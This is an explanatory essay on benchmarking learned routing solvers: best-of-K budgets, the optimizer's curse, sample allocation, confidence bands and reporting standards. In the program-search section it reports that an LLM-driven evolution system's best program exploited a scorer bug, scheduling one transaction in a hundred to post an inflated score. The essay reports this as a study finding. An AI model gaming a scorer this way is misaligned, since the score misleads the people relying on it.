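
Jolly and Xavier (2026), in *Stabilized Best-of-K Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, trained POMO with two methods and tested the results on 10,000 instances with 100 cities each. Leader Reward, an existing method, concentrates on the best of the 100 tours that POMO builds for each training instance and divides the training signal from the other 99 by 40. Their own method spreads the credit over every tour that could be the best in a random group of eight. They used the same architecture and training schedule for both and trained each version three times with different random seeds.

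They then drew 2,048 random tours per instance from each network, divided them into separate groups of K, and averaged the best tour from each group. The table gives the mean lengths over the three seeds. The optimal tours average 7.765.

| Samples (K) | Leader Reward | Stabilized recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9392 | 7.9454 |
| 2 | 7.8625 | 7.8352 |
| 4 | 7.8313 | 7.8060 |
| 8 | 7.8136 | 7.7944 |
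| 16 | 7.8021 | 7.7880 |
| 32 | 7.7940 | 7.7839 |
| 64 | 7.7880 | 7.7811 |
| 128 | 7.7834 | 7.7789 |

Leader Reward produces shorter solutions than the stabilized network with one sample, but longer ones with two or more. The difference in length shrinks from 0.027 at two samples to 0.0045 at 128. From eight samples on, though, the stabilized network consistently needs about a quarter as many samples as Leader Reward to reach the same length. For example, its best of 16 samples is as short as Leader Reward's best of 64.

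The evidence is strongest around K = 8, where the stabilized networks led by 0.0259, 0.0068 and 0.0252 on the three seeds and every one of them beat every Leader Reward network. At K = 128, the result went the other way on one of the three seeds, by 0.0011. Leader Reward's lead at K = 1 is less certain because it is only 0.0062, smaller than the difference between the best and worst seed of either method at K = 8. Jolly and Xavier had decided not to run a formal test with fewer than six seeds. Even if every pair favours the same method, the usual rank test can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/8 with three pairs, or below 1/64 with six.

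The result also depends on the decoding rule. If each network builds a single greedy tour, the stabilized recipe wins (7.8664 against 7.8948), although it lost with a single random tour. With POMO's usual 800 greedy tours, Leader Reward wins (7.7662 against 7.7669) and is ahead in all three seeds. A difference of 0.0007 is too small to matter in practice, but a table with three decimals would show 7.766 against 7.767, and many readers would conclude that Leader Reward is the better method.

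Such reversals are to be expected when a model is trained for a particular number of samples. Walder and Karkhanis found in experiments with language models that the best score with k samples came from the model trained for k samples, or for the nearest number they had tried. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that raising the training target from two attempts to four made two language models worse at solving problems in one attempt and better at solving them in 256. A researcher who trains for eight samples and also tests with eight has therefore chosen a favourable budget, perhaps without meaning to. A budget can also be favourable without matching the training target exactly. Jolly and Xavier trained for eight samples, but their largest lead in tour length came at two.

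### Program search with two kinds of budget

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found similar reversals among systems in which a language model writes and revises programs. These systems have two budgets, the number of independent runs and the number of revisions per run. Papers usually report one to three runs of a fixed length. Oved and colleagues ran three systems 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 revisions per run, and used the stored scores to calculate the expected best result for every combination of the two budgets.

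The table shows three of the tasks, with 200 revisions per run. The Cloudcast task is to send data to many places at low cost. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them has as large an area as possible. Higher scores are better, and ranks are in brackets.

| Task and number of runs | AdaEvolve | EvoX | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
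| Cloudcast (thousandths), one run | 1.50 (1) | 1.19 (3) | 1.33 (2) |
| Cloudcast (thousandths), best of 40 | 1.59 (2) | 1.82 (1) | 1.52 (3) |
| Heilbronn (hundredths), one run | 3.039 (1) | 2.955 (2) | 2.931 (3) |
| Heilbronn (hundredths), best of 40 | 3.498 (2) | 3.523 (1) | 3.388 (3) |
| Transaction scheduling, one run | 4,766 (1) | 4,255 (2) | 4,229 (3) |
| Transaction scheduling, best of 40 | 21,277 (1) | 4,386 (3) | 4,973 (2) |

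On Cloudcast, EvoX goes from last to first. The best way to divide a total budget also differs between systems. On a task about scheduling language-model requests, with 800 revisions in total, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 revisions, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. A comparison that gives both systems the same run length therefore favours one of them.

The best-of-40 rows are less reliable than the averages over single runs. Each system had only 40 runs, so one lucky run can determine its best of 40, whereas the average uses all 40. A second set of 40 runs might put EvoX lower on Cloudcast.

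The 21,277 on transaction scheduling comes from an error in the scoring program, which never checks that a schedule includes every transaction. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one of the 100 transactions in each workload and skipped the rest. Two of its 40 runs did this, so a study with three runs would have had a 15% chance of including at least one of them. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, and AdaEvolve's first place with a budget of one run also comes from the error. Larger budgets make this problem more likely, because there are more chances for a run to exploit the scorer and only the highest score is kept. For tours and independent sets, a program can prevent this by checking every constraint before it compares scores.

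### Choosing settings on the test set

A learned solver has many settings besides N. The researcher chooses a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training), a decoding rule and a sampling temperature. In *RL4CO*, a software library and benchmark for learned solvers, Berto, Hua and colleagues (2023) tested POMO on vehicle routing with 50 customers. Solution quality varied with the decoding rule, the number of samples, the temperature and top-p, a setting that excludes the least probable choices at each step. On a scheduling problem, switching one network from greedy decoding to the best of 128 samples cut its gap from 4.8% to 1.8%.

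When a researcher tries several settings on the test set and reports the best score, they add a second round of selection to best-of-N. A user can't repeat this selection on a new instance, just as they can't repeat the choice of the best complete run.

Decision theorists call the resulting error the optimizer's curse. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the original paper by Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero. Each option's estimated value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and expects its estimated value will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

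The disappointment is smaller when one option really is better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the following figures, which replace earlier ones that a simulation error had made too low:

| Distance between the true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
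| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Even when the choice is right almost three quarters of the time, the winner's score is too high by about half a standard deviation.

For solvers, lower scores are better and the error goes the other way. If $\hat C_g$ is the mean gap that setting $g$ gets on the test set, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_g \hat C_g\right] \le \min_g \mathbb{E}\left[\hat C_g\right],$$

because the minimum is never higher than the result of any particular setting. Suppose a researcher tries five temperatures with each of four checkpoints, and all 20 combinations have a true mean gap of 1%. The test set has 100 instances whose gaps have a standard deviation of one percentage point, so each measured mean has a standard error of 0.1 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 means would average 0.81%.

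In practice the errors are correlated, because every setting runs on the same instances and a hard test set raises all the means together. With a correlation of 0.9, the best mean would average about 0.94%. With 10,000 instances instead of 100, the error would be ten times smaller still and would rarely matter. The optimizer's curse is therefore a bigger problem for tests on eight graphs or 11 library instances than for the usual large sets of random cities.

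A large test set doesn't solve the problem of choosing N after seeing the results. The curves in the study by Jolly and Xavier come from 10,000 instances, so noise from the choice of instances is small. But a supporter of Leader Reward could still report only the result for 800 greedy tours, and a supporter of the stabilized recipe only the best of eight. Both results would be accurate, but readers who saw only one wouldn't learn that the other method wins at a different budget.

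### Moving samples from one instance to another

Bae's work on sample budgets is a documented case of the optimizer's curse in this field. Solvers normally draw the same number of samples for every instance, and Bae asked how much better the results would be if the same total went to the instances that benefit most. Suppose there are two instances and four samples to spend, with these expected gaps:

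| Samples | Instance A | Instance B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.85% |

Giving instances A and B two samples each leaves a total gap of 4.9%. Giving A three and B one leaves 4.0%, a reduction of 18%. Because each further sample reduces an instance's expected gap by less than the one before, the best division comes from giving every instance one sample, then giving each further sample to the instance whose expected gap falls most.

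The rule needs the curves, and the measured gain depends on how the researcher estimates them. Bae used three methods on 50 ordinary instances with 100 cities. Each instance had a fixed pool of 800 tours and an average budget of 100. The table gives the reduction in the total gap compared with an equal division:

| Estimate of the curves | POMO | Attention Model | Sym-NCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 200 random orderings | 2.23% | 2.57% | 2.21% |
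| Half the tours to decide, half to evaluate | 0.49% | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| Exact curves | 1.57% | 1.12% | 1.19% |

Since the pool is fixed, the exact curves give the true answer, so the other two rows can be checked against them.

Averaging over 200 random orderings overstated the gain because it left some noise in the curves. The rule selects the steepest drops, some of which are only noise. When the researcher then evaluates the new division on the same curves, those drops count as real improvements.

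Splitting the tours in half is the usual remedy, but here it made the gain look three to seven times smaller than it was. A curve from 400 tours differs from the curve for all 800, and a division that suits the full pool does worse on a separate half.

These biases led *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (Bae, 2026) to conclude wrongly in August that the gains of about 2% were an illusion and that no gain was detectable on the training distribution. The evidence was an earlier set of split-sample estimates whose 95% intervals all included zero. The true values in the table lie above all three intervals, so collecting more data of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake. Bae withdrew the conclusion in November in a notice at the top of the paper, citing a recomputation in *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026). Bae had been right that the first estimates were too high, but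 had treated an estimate with a downward bias as the truth.

The correction reduces the gap by only 1.1% to 1.6% of its size. Since the gap is about 1%, this shortens the tours by roughly a hundredth of a percent. Equal budgets are therefore close to optimal on instances like those a solver was trained on, and the usual convention doesn't put the solver at a noticeable disadvantage there.

Exact curves also don't remove all of the optimizer's curse when the samples are random draws instead of a fixed pool. Chance still affects the stored draws, and the method uses the same draws to choose the division and to evaluate it. In Bae's simulations where the true gain was zero, the method reported average gains of 0.15% to 0.52%.

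### When moving samples helps

The gains were much larger when half of the 100 instances had clustered cities, unlike the training data:

| Solver | Mean gap, 100 samples each | Share of the gap removed | Reduction in tour length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 26.4% | 13.3% | 1.84% |
| Sym-NCO | 15.9% | 11.8% | 1.14% |
| POMO | 15.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Even with 1,000 samples, the first two solvers' gaps were 35 and 27 times as large on the clustered instances as on the ordinary ones. POMO's gap was only 2.4 times as large, so moving samples between the two groups gained almost nothing.

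Bae then looked for a property of a test set that would predict the gain, and measured each instance's difficulty by the solver's average gap on it. To keep luck from creating a false relationship, Bae calculated difficulty from the first 200 samples of each instance and the gain from the other 800. The variation in difficulty within a set predicted the gain. For the Attention Model and Sym-NCO, the correlation was about 0.8 when the instances differed in how tightly their cities clustered, and 0.4 to 0.5 when they differed in size. Average difficulty was a poor guide, because harder sets gained more when clustering varied but less when size varied.

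One of these results depends on a choice Bae made after seeing data. Bae had registered the tests in advance, with the split-sample estimate as the measure of gain. On that measure, the prediction failed for the Attention Model on instances of different sizes. It passed after Bae switched to exact curves. The switch is well justified apart from this result, because the fixed pools show which estimate is right. Bae still reports the failure as the outcome of the registered test.

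A user doesn't know the curves beforehand and has to use some of the samples to estimate them. Bae's best rule drew 20 samples per instance, fitted a power law to each curve, and used the fits to divide the rest of the budget, refitting halfway through. It achieved 88% to 93% of the possible gain for the two fragile solvers, but made POMO's total gap 1.35% worse than equal budgets did. When every sample gets a 2-opt pass, the possible gain is only a few hundredths of a percent of tour length.

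The pattern is different for tasks that an attempt either solves or fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, attempt $k+1$ adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the chance of success. This increase is small for tasks that the model almost never solves and for tasks that earlier attempts have probably solved. In Bae's tests on mathematics, programming and formal proofs, giving the hardest tasks the most attempts worked well on sets that the model mostly solved. On sets that it mostly failed, the best published rule of this kind achieved at most 13% of the possible gain.

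### Fixing the budget or reporting the curve

Researchers can avoid the optimizer's curse by choosing the temperature, checkpoint and decoding rule on one set of instances and reporting the result on another. This is easy for random routing problems, because a computer can generate as many new instances as needed. Researchers should tune the classical heuristic the same way. Min's complaint that Xia and colleagues had tuned only their own method would also apply to a paper that tunes its network and runs LKH-3 at its default settings.

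Using separate data to choose the number of samples, N, won't prevent a biased choice, because a researcher can pick a favourable N on those instances too. The reason for choosing N should be unrelated to which method wins, such as how long a dispatcher can wait or the use of 1,280 samples in earlier papers.

Researchers can instead publish the whole best-of-k curve for both methods. This takes no extra sampling if they have saved the objective value of every sample up to the largest budget. Readers can then look up their own budget and see whether the curves cross. Researchers still need the separate data, because someone who tries 20 temperatures can publish the best of 20 curves.

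### Data that would settle a disputed ranking

An apparent crossing between two curves on a plot may not be real. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually makes a language model better at solving them in one attempt, but the original model often seems to overtake it when both get hundreds of attempts. Researchers have argued for some time about whether such crossings are real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, worked out what evidence would establish one.

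Yang starts from the difference between the two models on the same problems. For routing, with $m$ instances, the equivalent is

$$D(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[f_{A,i}(k) - f_{B,i}(k)\right],$$

where $f_{A,i}(k)$ is the expected best gap of method A on instance $i$ with $k$ samples. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some instances being harder for both. The next step is a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once. Separate error bars at each k aren't enough, because the estimates at neighbouring values reuse nearly the same samples and tend to be wrong together. A crossing has support only if the band lies entirely on one side of zero at some budget and entirely on the other side at a larger one.

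By this standard, only one of nine public models narrowly showed a crossing, and none did after Yang corrected for having tested nine. A larger test, with 1,060 new problems and 128 answers per problem, established some crossings. One model was ahead of its original for up to 10 attempts and behind from 61 on, with the order unclear in between. The limit on answer length also affected the result. On a set of 1,000 problems, the same pair of models showed no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one with 16,000 and a clear one with 32,000, because the short limits cut off many of the original model's answers.

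Yang found that adding problems improves the precision much more than adding samples per problem. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true differences between instances and $v/n$ is the noise from having only $n$ samples for each, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2 + v/n}{m}.$$

Suppose $\tau^2$ is 1 and $v/n$ is 0.25. Doubling the number of instances halves the variance, while doubling the number of samples per instance reduces it by only 10%.

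This is enough to rank two particular networks, but not two ways of training them, because retraining with another seed gives a different network and adding test instances doesn't show how different it would be. In the study by Jolly and Xavier, the lead at eight samples averaged 0.0193 with a standard error of about 0.006, nearly all of which probably comes from variation among the three training seeds. Running their six networks on another 10,000 instances would hardly reduce the standard error, but training three more pairs would.

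To settle a dispute between a learned solver and a randomised heuristic, researchers would need the objective value of every attempt by both methods on the same few thousand instances, with several times as many attempts per instance as the largest budget in dispute. They would choose both methods' settings beforehand, using other instances. If the claim is about a training method, they would repeat this with at least six trained networks. If the uncertainty band for the difference between the methods still includes zero at the budget a user cares about, the data don't show which method is better at that budget.

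## What a win can claim and how to report it

A paper that reports its learned solver "outperforms" a heuristic may be making any of five claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Better from one attempt | The average result of a single attempt by each method, with the decoding rule stated |
| Better at a stated N | The average best-of-N result for both methods, with N fixed beforehand |
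| Better at equal time | Both methods stopped after the same time on named hardware |
| Better at every budget tested | Both curves, with a lead larger than the margin of error at every point |
| Cheaper over a deployment | The cost per instance at equal quality, the training cost and the expected number of instances |

A solver can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a learned solver and a randomised heuristic have these mean gaps on 1,000 vehicle routing instances (the numbers are invented):

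| Attempts by each | Learned solver | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Solving one instance at a time, the network draws 100 samples in half a second on a GPU, while the heuristic completes 1,000 runs in the same time on one CPU thread.

The learned solver is worse than the heuristic at one attempt but better at N = 100. Its developers could claim a lead from 10 to 1,000 attempts, but not at every budget tested. The learned solver also wins by 1.2% to 1.5% at half a second, but that claim has to include the hardware, because with 32 threads the heuristic would finish about 32,000 runs in that time.

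Which solver uses less energy depends on the solution quality a user needs. Suppose the user needs a mean gap of 1.5%, which the network reaches with 50 samples and 60 joules per instance, and the heuristic reaches with 1,000 runs and 10 joules. The network can then never save enough energy to offset its training. If the user needs a gap of 1.2%, the network might use less energy, because the heuristic doesn't reach that gap in 1,000 runs.

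A claim about energy use in deployment also needs a margin of error, which may have no upper limit. Afifi resampled the energy measurements 2,000 times and recalculated the break-even number of instances each time. That number was infinite whenever the network saved no energy in a resample. Each network's pass or fail on quality stayed fixed across resamples, so the intervals don't include the risk that a network that barely passed would fail on other instances.

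### What a mean gap leaves out

The average gap, the number of instances won and the worst result can each favour a different solver. In this invented example, three solvers attempt the same five instances:

| Solver | Gaps on the five instances | Mean | Instances won | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 8% | 2.0% | 4 | 8% |
| B | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 3.5% | 1.5% | 0 | 3.5% |
| C | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 2.0% | 1 | 2% |

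A company that pays for every kilometre would choose B, which has the lowest total if the routes are about equally long, but one whose drivers can't exceed their legal hours might prefer C.

A method can also win on individual instances while clearly losing overall. In *Neural Cluster First, Route Second*, Chin and Schiffer (2026) trained a network to divide customers among vehicles and used LKH-3 to plan each route. On a standard test set of 10,000 instances with 100 customers each, their method found shorter routes than the LKH-3 reference on 174 instances, but its mean gap was 2.73%. Some of the 174 wins may reflect weak reference solutions, because HGS's routes on this set were on average 0.53% shorter than the reference.

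The way a paper expresses a difference matters too. With eight samples, the recipe that Jolly and Xavier tested produced tours 0.25% shorter than those of Leader Reward, which made the gap to the optimum 40% smaller. They report both figures. Giving only the second would make the improvement sound much larger.

### Solutions that break a constraint

A mean gap taken only over valid solutions looks better when a solver fails on hard instances. Suppose a network finds valid routes on 80 of 100 instances, with a mean gap of 2%, and a heuristic solves all 100 with a mean gap of 2.5%. If the network's user has to fall back on a simple rule with a 7% gap for the other 20 instances, the network's mean gap over all 100 rises to 3%, which is worse than the heuristic's. A paper should therefore report the share of valid solutions and a mean that includes the fallback.

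The fallback's running time counts as well. One version of Chin and Schiffer's program fixes the assignments that the network is most confident about and gives an exact solver up to 100 seconds for the rest. If the solver finds no valid assignment, the program releases a tenth of the fixed customers and tries again. On 128 instances with 1,000 customers, these limits should have kept the total below about 800 seconds, but with retries one configuration took 1,240 seconds. Chin and Schiffer report and explain the longer time.

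Time limits create a similar problem for tests that measure how long a solver takes to reach a target. If a run stops at 600 seconds without reaching the target, we know only that its time is at least 600 seconds. Chiarandini and colleagues warn that the usual statistical tests are not appropriate for such data. They suggest looking to survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

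### Wins outside the training distribution

Most random test instances come from the same distribution as the training instances, so a win on them may not extend to other instances. Chin and Schiffer trained a network on instances with 100 customers and vehicles that hold 50 units. On 1,000 customers with the same vehicles, one version had a gap of 3.8%. When the vehicles held 250 units, the gap rose to 22.3%. Replacing all customer locations with new ones in the same square worsened the results much less. So an accurate claim has to include the vehicle capacity as well as the number of customers.

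Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, studied instances that resemble one another more than usual. They created fixed sets of 200 to 10,000 possible locations and drew 100 locations from a set for each instance, much as a delivery company serves some of its regular customers each day. They retrained four learned solvers on instances from each set and tested them on 128 new ones. Every solver had the same time limit per instance, and networks that would have finished early used the remaining time for simulated annealing.

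These are some of their vehicle routing results after 50 seconds, with gaps relative to HGS:

| Locations | POMO | BQ | SGBS | NeuOpt | LKH-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half clustered, 10,000 | −3.94% | 3.05% | −4.22% | −1.97% | 0.22% |
| Half clustered, 200 | 1.35% | 1.24% | 1.68% | 8.12% | 0.17% |
| Uniform, 10,000 | 3.44% | 1.68% | 2.99% | 5.40% | 1.69% |

SGBS, which adds a search and further training to POMO's network, went from 4.22% better than HGS to 2.99% worse when the layout changed. On the travelling salesman problem, no learned solver beat LKH-3 by more than 0.01%. Thyssens and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on the distribution of instances and that learned solvers can compete when training and test instances match.

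The general conclusion is well supported, but the 4.22% lead is suspiciously large. In Vidal's tests, HGS came within 0.1% of the best-known routes on the smallest benchmark instances, which have 100 to 109 customers, so there is little room for improvement at this size. LKH-3, a very different program, also came within 0.22% of HGS in this comparison. The learned solvers and the classical programs may have been solving slightly different problems, for example because of how one program rounded distances or limited the number of vehicles. Running an exact solver such as VRPSolver could test this.

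Training on the fixed locations didn't always help either. With 10 seconds per instance on the travelling salesman problem, it reduced SGBS's gap from 0.49% to 0.29% on one layout but raised it from 0.05% to 0.93% on the uniform one.

### A simple rule on a standard test set

Chin and Schiffer found a surprising result on the vehicle routing test set published with the learned solver LEHD. They assigned customers to vehicles with the sweep heuristic, the rotating-line rule, and used LKH-3 to order the stops on each route. They then repeated the test on instances they had generated themselves:

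| Customers | LEHD test set, gap to LKH-3 | New instances, gap to HGS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| 200 | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| 500 | 14.2% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 24.9% |

With 1,000 customers, this decades-old rule beat both the learned solver BQ with greedy decoding (9.8%) and every version of Chin and Schiffer's network (at least 27.9%) on the LEHD set. The LEHD solver was only slightly ahead of the rule, at 4.9%.

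Chin and Schiffer suspect, but do not establish, that the LKH-3 reference solutions for 1,000 customers are far from optimal, which would make every method's gap look too small. Their table suggests that this is at most a small part of the explanation. HGS's routes on the set are 2.2% shorter than the reference. Measured against HGS's routes, the sweep heuristic's gap would be about 7.6%, still far below 24.9%.

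A difference in vehicle capacity is a more likely cause. Vehicles in the standard set hold 250 units at this size, enough for about 50 customers. The new instances probably used a capacity of 50, since the sweep heuristic's results on them almost exactly match its results in another test in the paper that used that capacity. Each vehicle can then serve only ten customers, so the heuristic has to cut the map into about 100 very thin wedges instead of 20. The depot is also in the centre of the new instances but at a random position in the standard ones. Running the heuristic on each combination of capacity and depot position, and comparing it with HGS each time, would separate these effects.

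A negative gap on this set doesn't mean that a learned solver has beaten the best classical method. Chin and Schiffer list a gap of −0.2% for TAM, another learned solver, so it beats the LKH-3 reference but is still about two percentage points behind HGS.

### More samples or more instances

Some papers give no margin of error. *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) answers "No" to a checklist question about error bars because the optimality gap and running time are "deterministic". *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) gives much the same reason. But the test instances are chosen at random, training depends on a random seed, and running times vary, even though a greedy network always returns the same route for the same instance.

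Repeating a randomised method on the same instances shows how much its results vary from run to run, but not how it would have performed on other instances. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, similarly distinguishes between the noise from generating different answers to a question and the noise from the choice of questions. For repeated runs, Accorsi and colleagues suggest reporting the best and worst gaps as well as the average.

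In Yang's formula for the variance of a measured difference, $(\tau^2 + v/n)/m$, more samples per instance ($n$) reduce only the second term, while more instances ($m$) reduce both. Suppose the true difference varies between instances with a standard deviation of one percentage point ($\tau^2 = 1$), and sampling noise has a variance of 1 for a single sample ($v = 1$). A researcher can divide 100,000 samples in many ways, including these two:

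| Instances | Samples per instance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.32 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 points |

With ten instances, even an unlimited number of samples would leave the standard error at 0.32 points. Treating the 100,000 results as independent would give 0.0045 points, about 70 times too small. Campelo and Wanner (2020), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, call this pseudoreplication and say that the effective sample size is the number of instances.

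According to a result by Birattari, a fixed number of runs gives the most accurate average when it covers as many instances as possible, even if each instance gets only one run. A best-of-100 score still needs at least 100 samples per instance, so the researcher should allow for those first and then use the remaining runs to add instances.

Both methods should solve the same instances so that their gaps can be compared instance by instance. Anthropic's *Statistical approach to model evals* reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading language models' scores on the same questions. If two solvers' gaps have equal variance and a correlation of 0.7, a paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with 3.3 times as many instances.

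### Tests and margins of error

Accorsi and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. The researcher first averages each randomised method's results on each instance, then takes the difference between the two methods on every instance and ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The p-value is the probability that randomly assigned signs would produce a result at least as one-sided as the observed one.

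Accorsi and colleagues applied the test to HGS and SISR on the X instances. The mean gaps differed by only 0.08 points, but the one-sided p-value in favour of HGS was about 0.000004.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can favor the solver with the worse mean gap because it uses only the signs and ranks of the differences. Suppose a network beats a heuristic on nine instances by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 points, and loses on the tenth by 10 points. The loss has rank 10, and the ranks of the wins add up to 45. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of wins and losses, only 43 give the losses a rank total of 10 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 0.042. The network is significantly better at the usual 5% level, yet its mean gap is 0.55 points higher than the heuristic's.

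A bootstrap interval for the mean difference would reveal the problem. To compute it, the researcher draws instances at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, keeping both methods' results for each instance together. The researcher then calculates the mean difference for that set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the mean differences. In the example, the interval would include both wins and losses for the network, because about 35% of the resampled sets would omit the tenth instance and show a clear win, while most of the others would show a loss.

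Ten instances are too few for a reliable interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error bars, which are based on the central limit theorem, are often far too small with fewer than a few hundred test questions. With very large test sets, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so Campelo and Wanner recommend deciding beforehand what difference would matter in practice.

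Several tests on the same data need a correction. Chiarandini and colleagues point out that three tests at the 5% level have up to a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. For three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the last with 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, all three results are significant under Holm's method, but only the first is under Bonferroni.

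The number of tests also depends on the question. Comparing every pair of six solvers takes 15 tests, but comparing one new solver with the other five takes five.

### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| N and how the researcher chose it | Readers can't otherwise tell a customary budget from the most flattering of several |
| Single-sample score and decoding rule | It shows how good the network's solutions are before any selection |
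| Best-of-k curves for both methods | Readers can look up their own budget and see whether the ranking changes |
| Baseline's attempts and total time | Printing the best of ten runs beside the time for one makes the heuristic look too fast |
| Batch size | An average over 10,000 instances can be far shorter than the wait for one |
| Hardware, including CPU threads | The ranking at equal time can change on another machine |
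| Training time, hardware and energy | Users who must train their own network need these to find the break-even point |
| Solver versions and settings | "LKH-3" can refer to a run of a fraction of a second or one of many minutes |
| Share of valid solutions | A mean that leaves out failures can favour the less reliable solver |
| Stored cost of every sample | Others can recalculate the curves and tests without running the solvers again |

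The warning about the baseline's time comes from *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*. It also objects to timing a search only up to the moment it found its best solution, because a user can't know at that moment that the search won't find a better one. For tests at equal time, it recommends stopping each program after a fixed count, such as a number of search steps, and reporting the time as well, so that another researcher can repeat the same search on a different machine.

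Jolly and Xavier come close to this standard in a short paper. They list the test set, training schedule, seeds and main measure in one table, and publish the full sampling curve for each seed. They also state that they did not record training time, energy or peak memory, and that they tested only one problem with 100 cities, so readers do not have to guess what is missing.

Good records don't prevent mistakes. For example, Bae traced every number in the August paper on sample budgets to one of six files, but still had to withdraw one of the paper's main conclusions.

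### Rewriting a results sentence

The learned solver in the first example could appear in a paper like this:

> Our solver outperforms the heuristic, reducing the mean gap from 3.0% to 1.2%.

Both numbers are correct, but the first comes from one run of the heuristic and the second from the best of 100 samples. An accurate version would be longer:

> On 1,000 random instances similar to the training data, the best of 100 samples had a mean gap of 1.2%, compared with 1.8% for the best of 100 heuristic runs. With half a second per instance, the network on one GPU had a gap of 1.2%, and the heuristic on one CPU thread had 1.5%. A single sample had a larger gap than a single heuristic run (4.0% against 3.0%).

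The 1.8-point improvement in the original sentence shrinks to 0.6 points when both methods get the same number of attempts, and to 0.3 points when they get the same amount of time. A real paper would also report a 95% interval for each difference.
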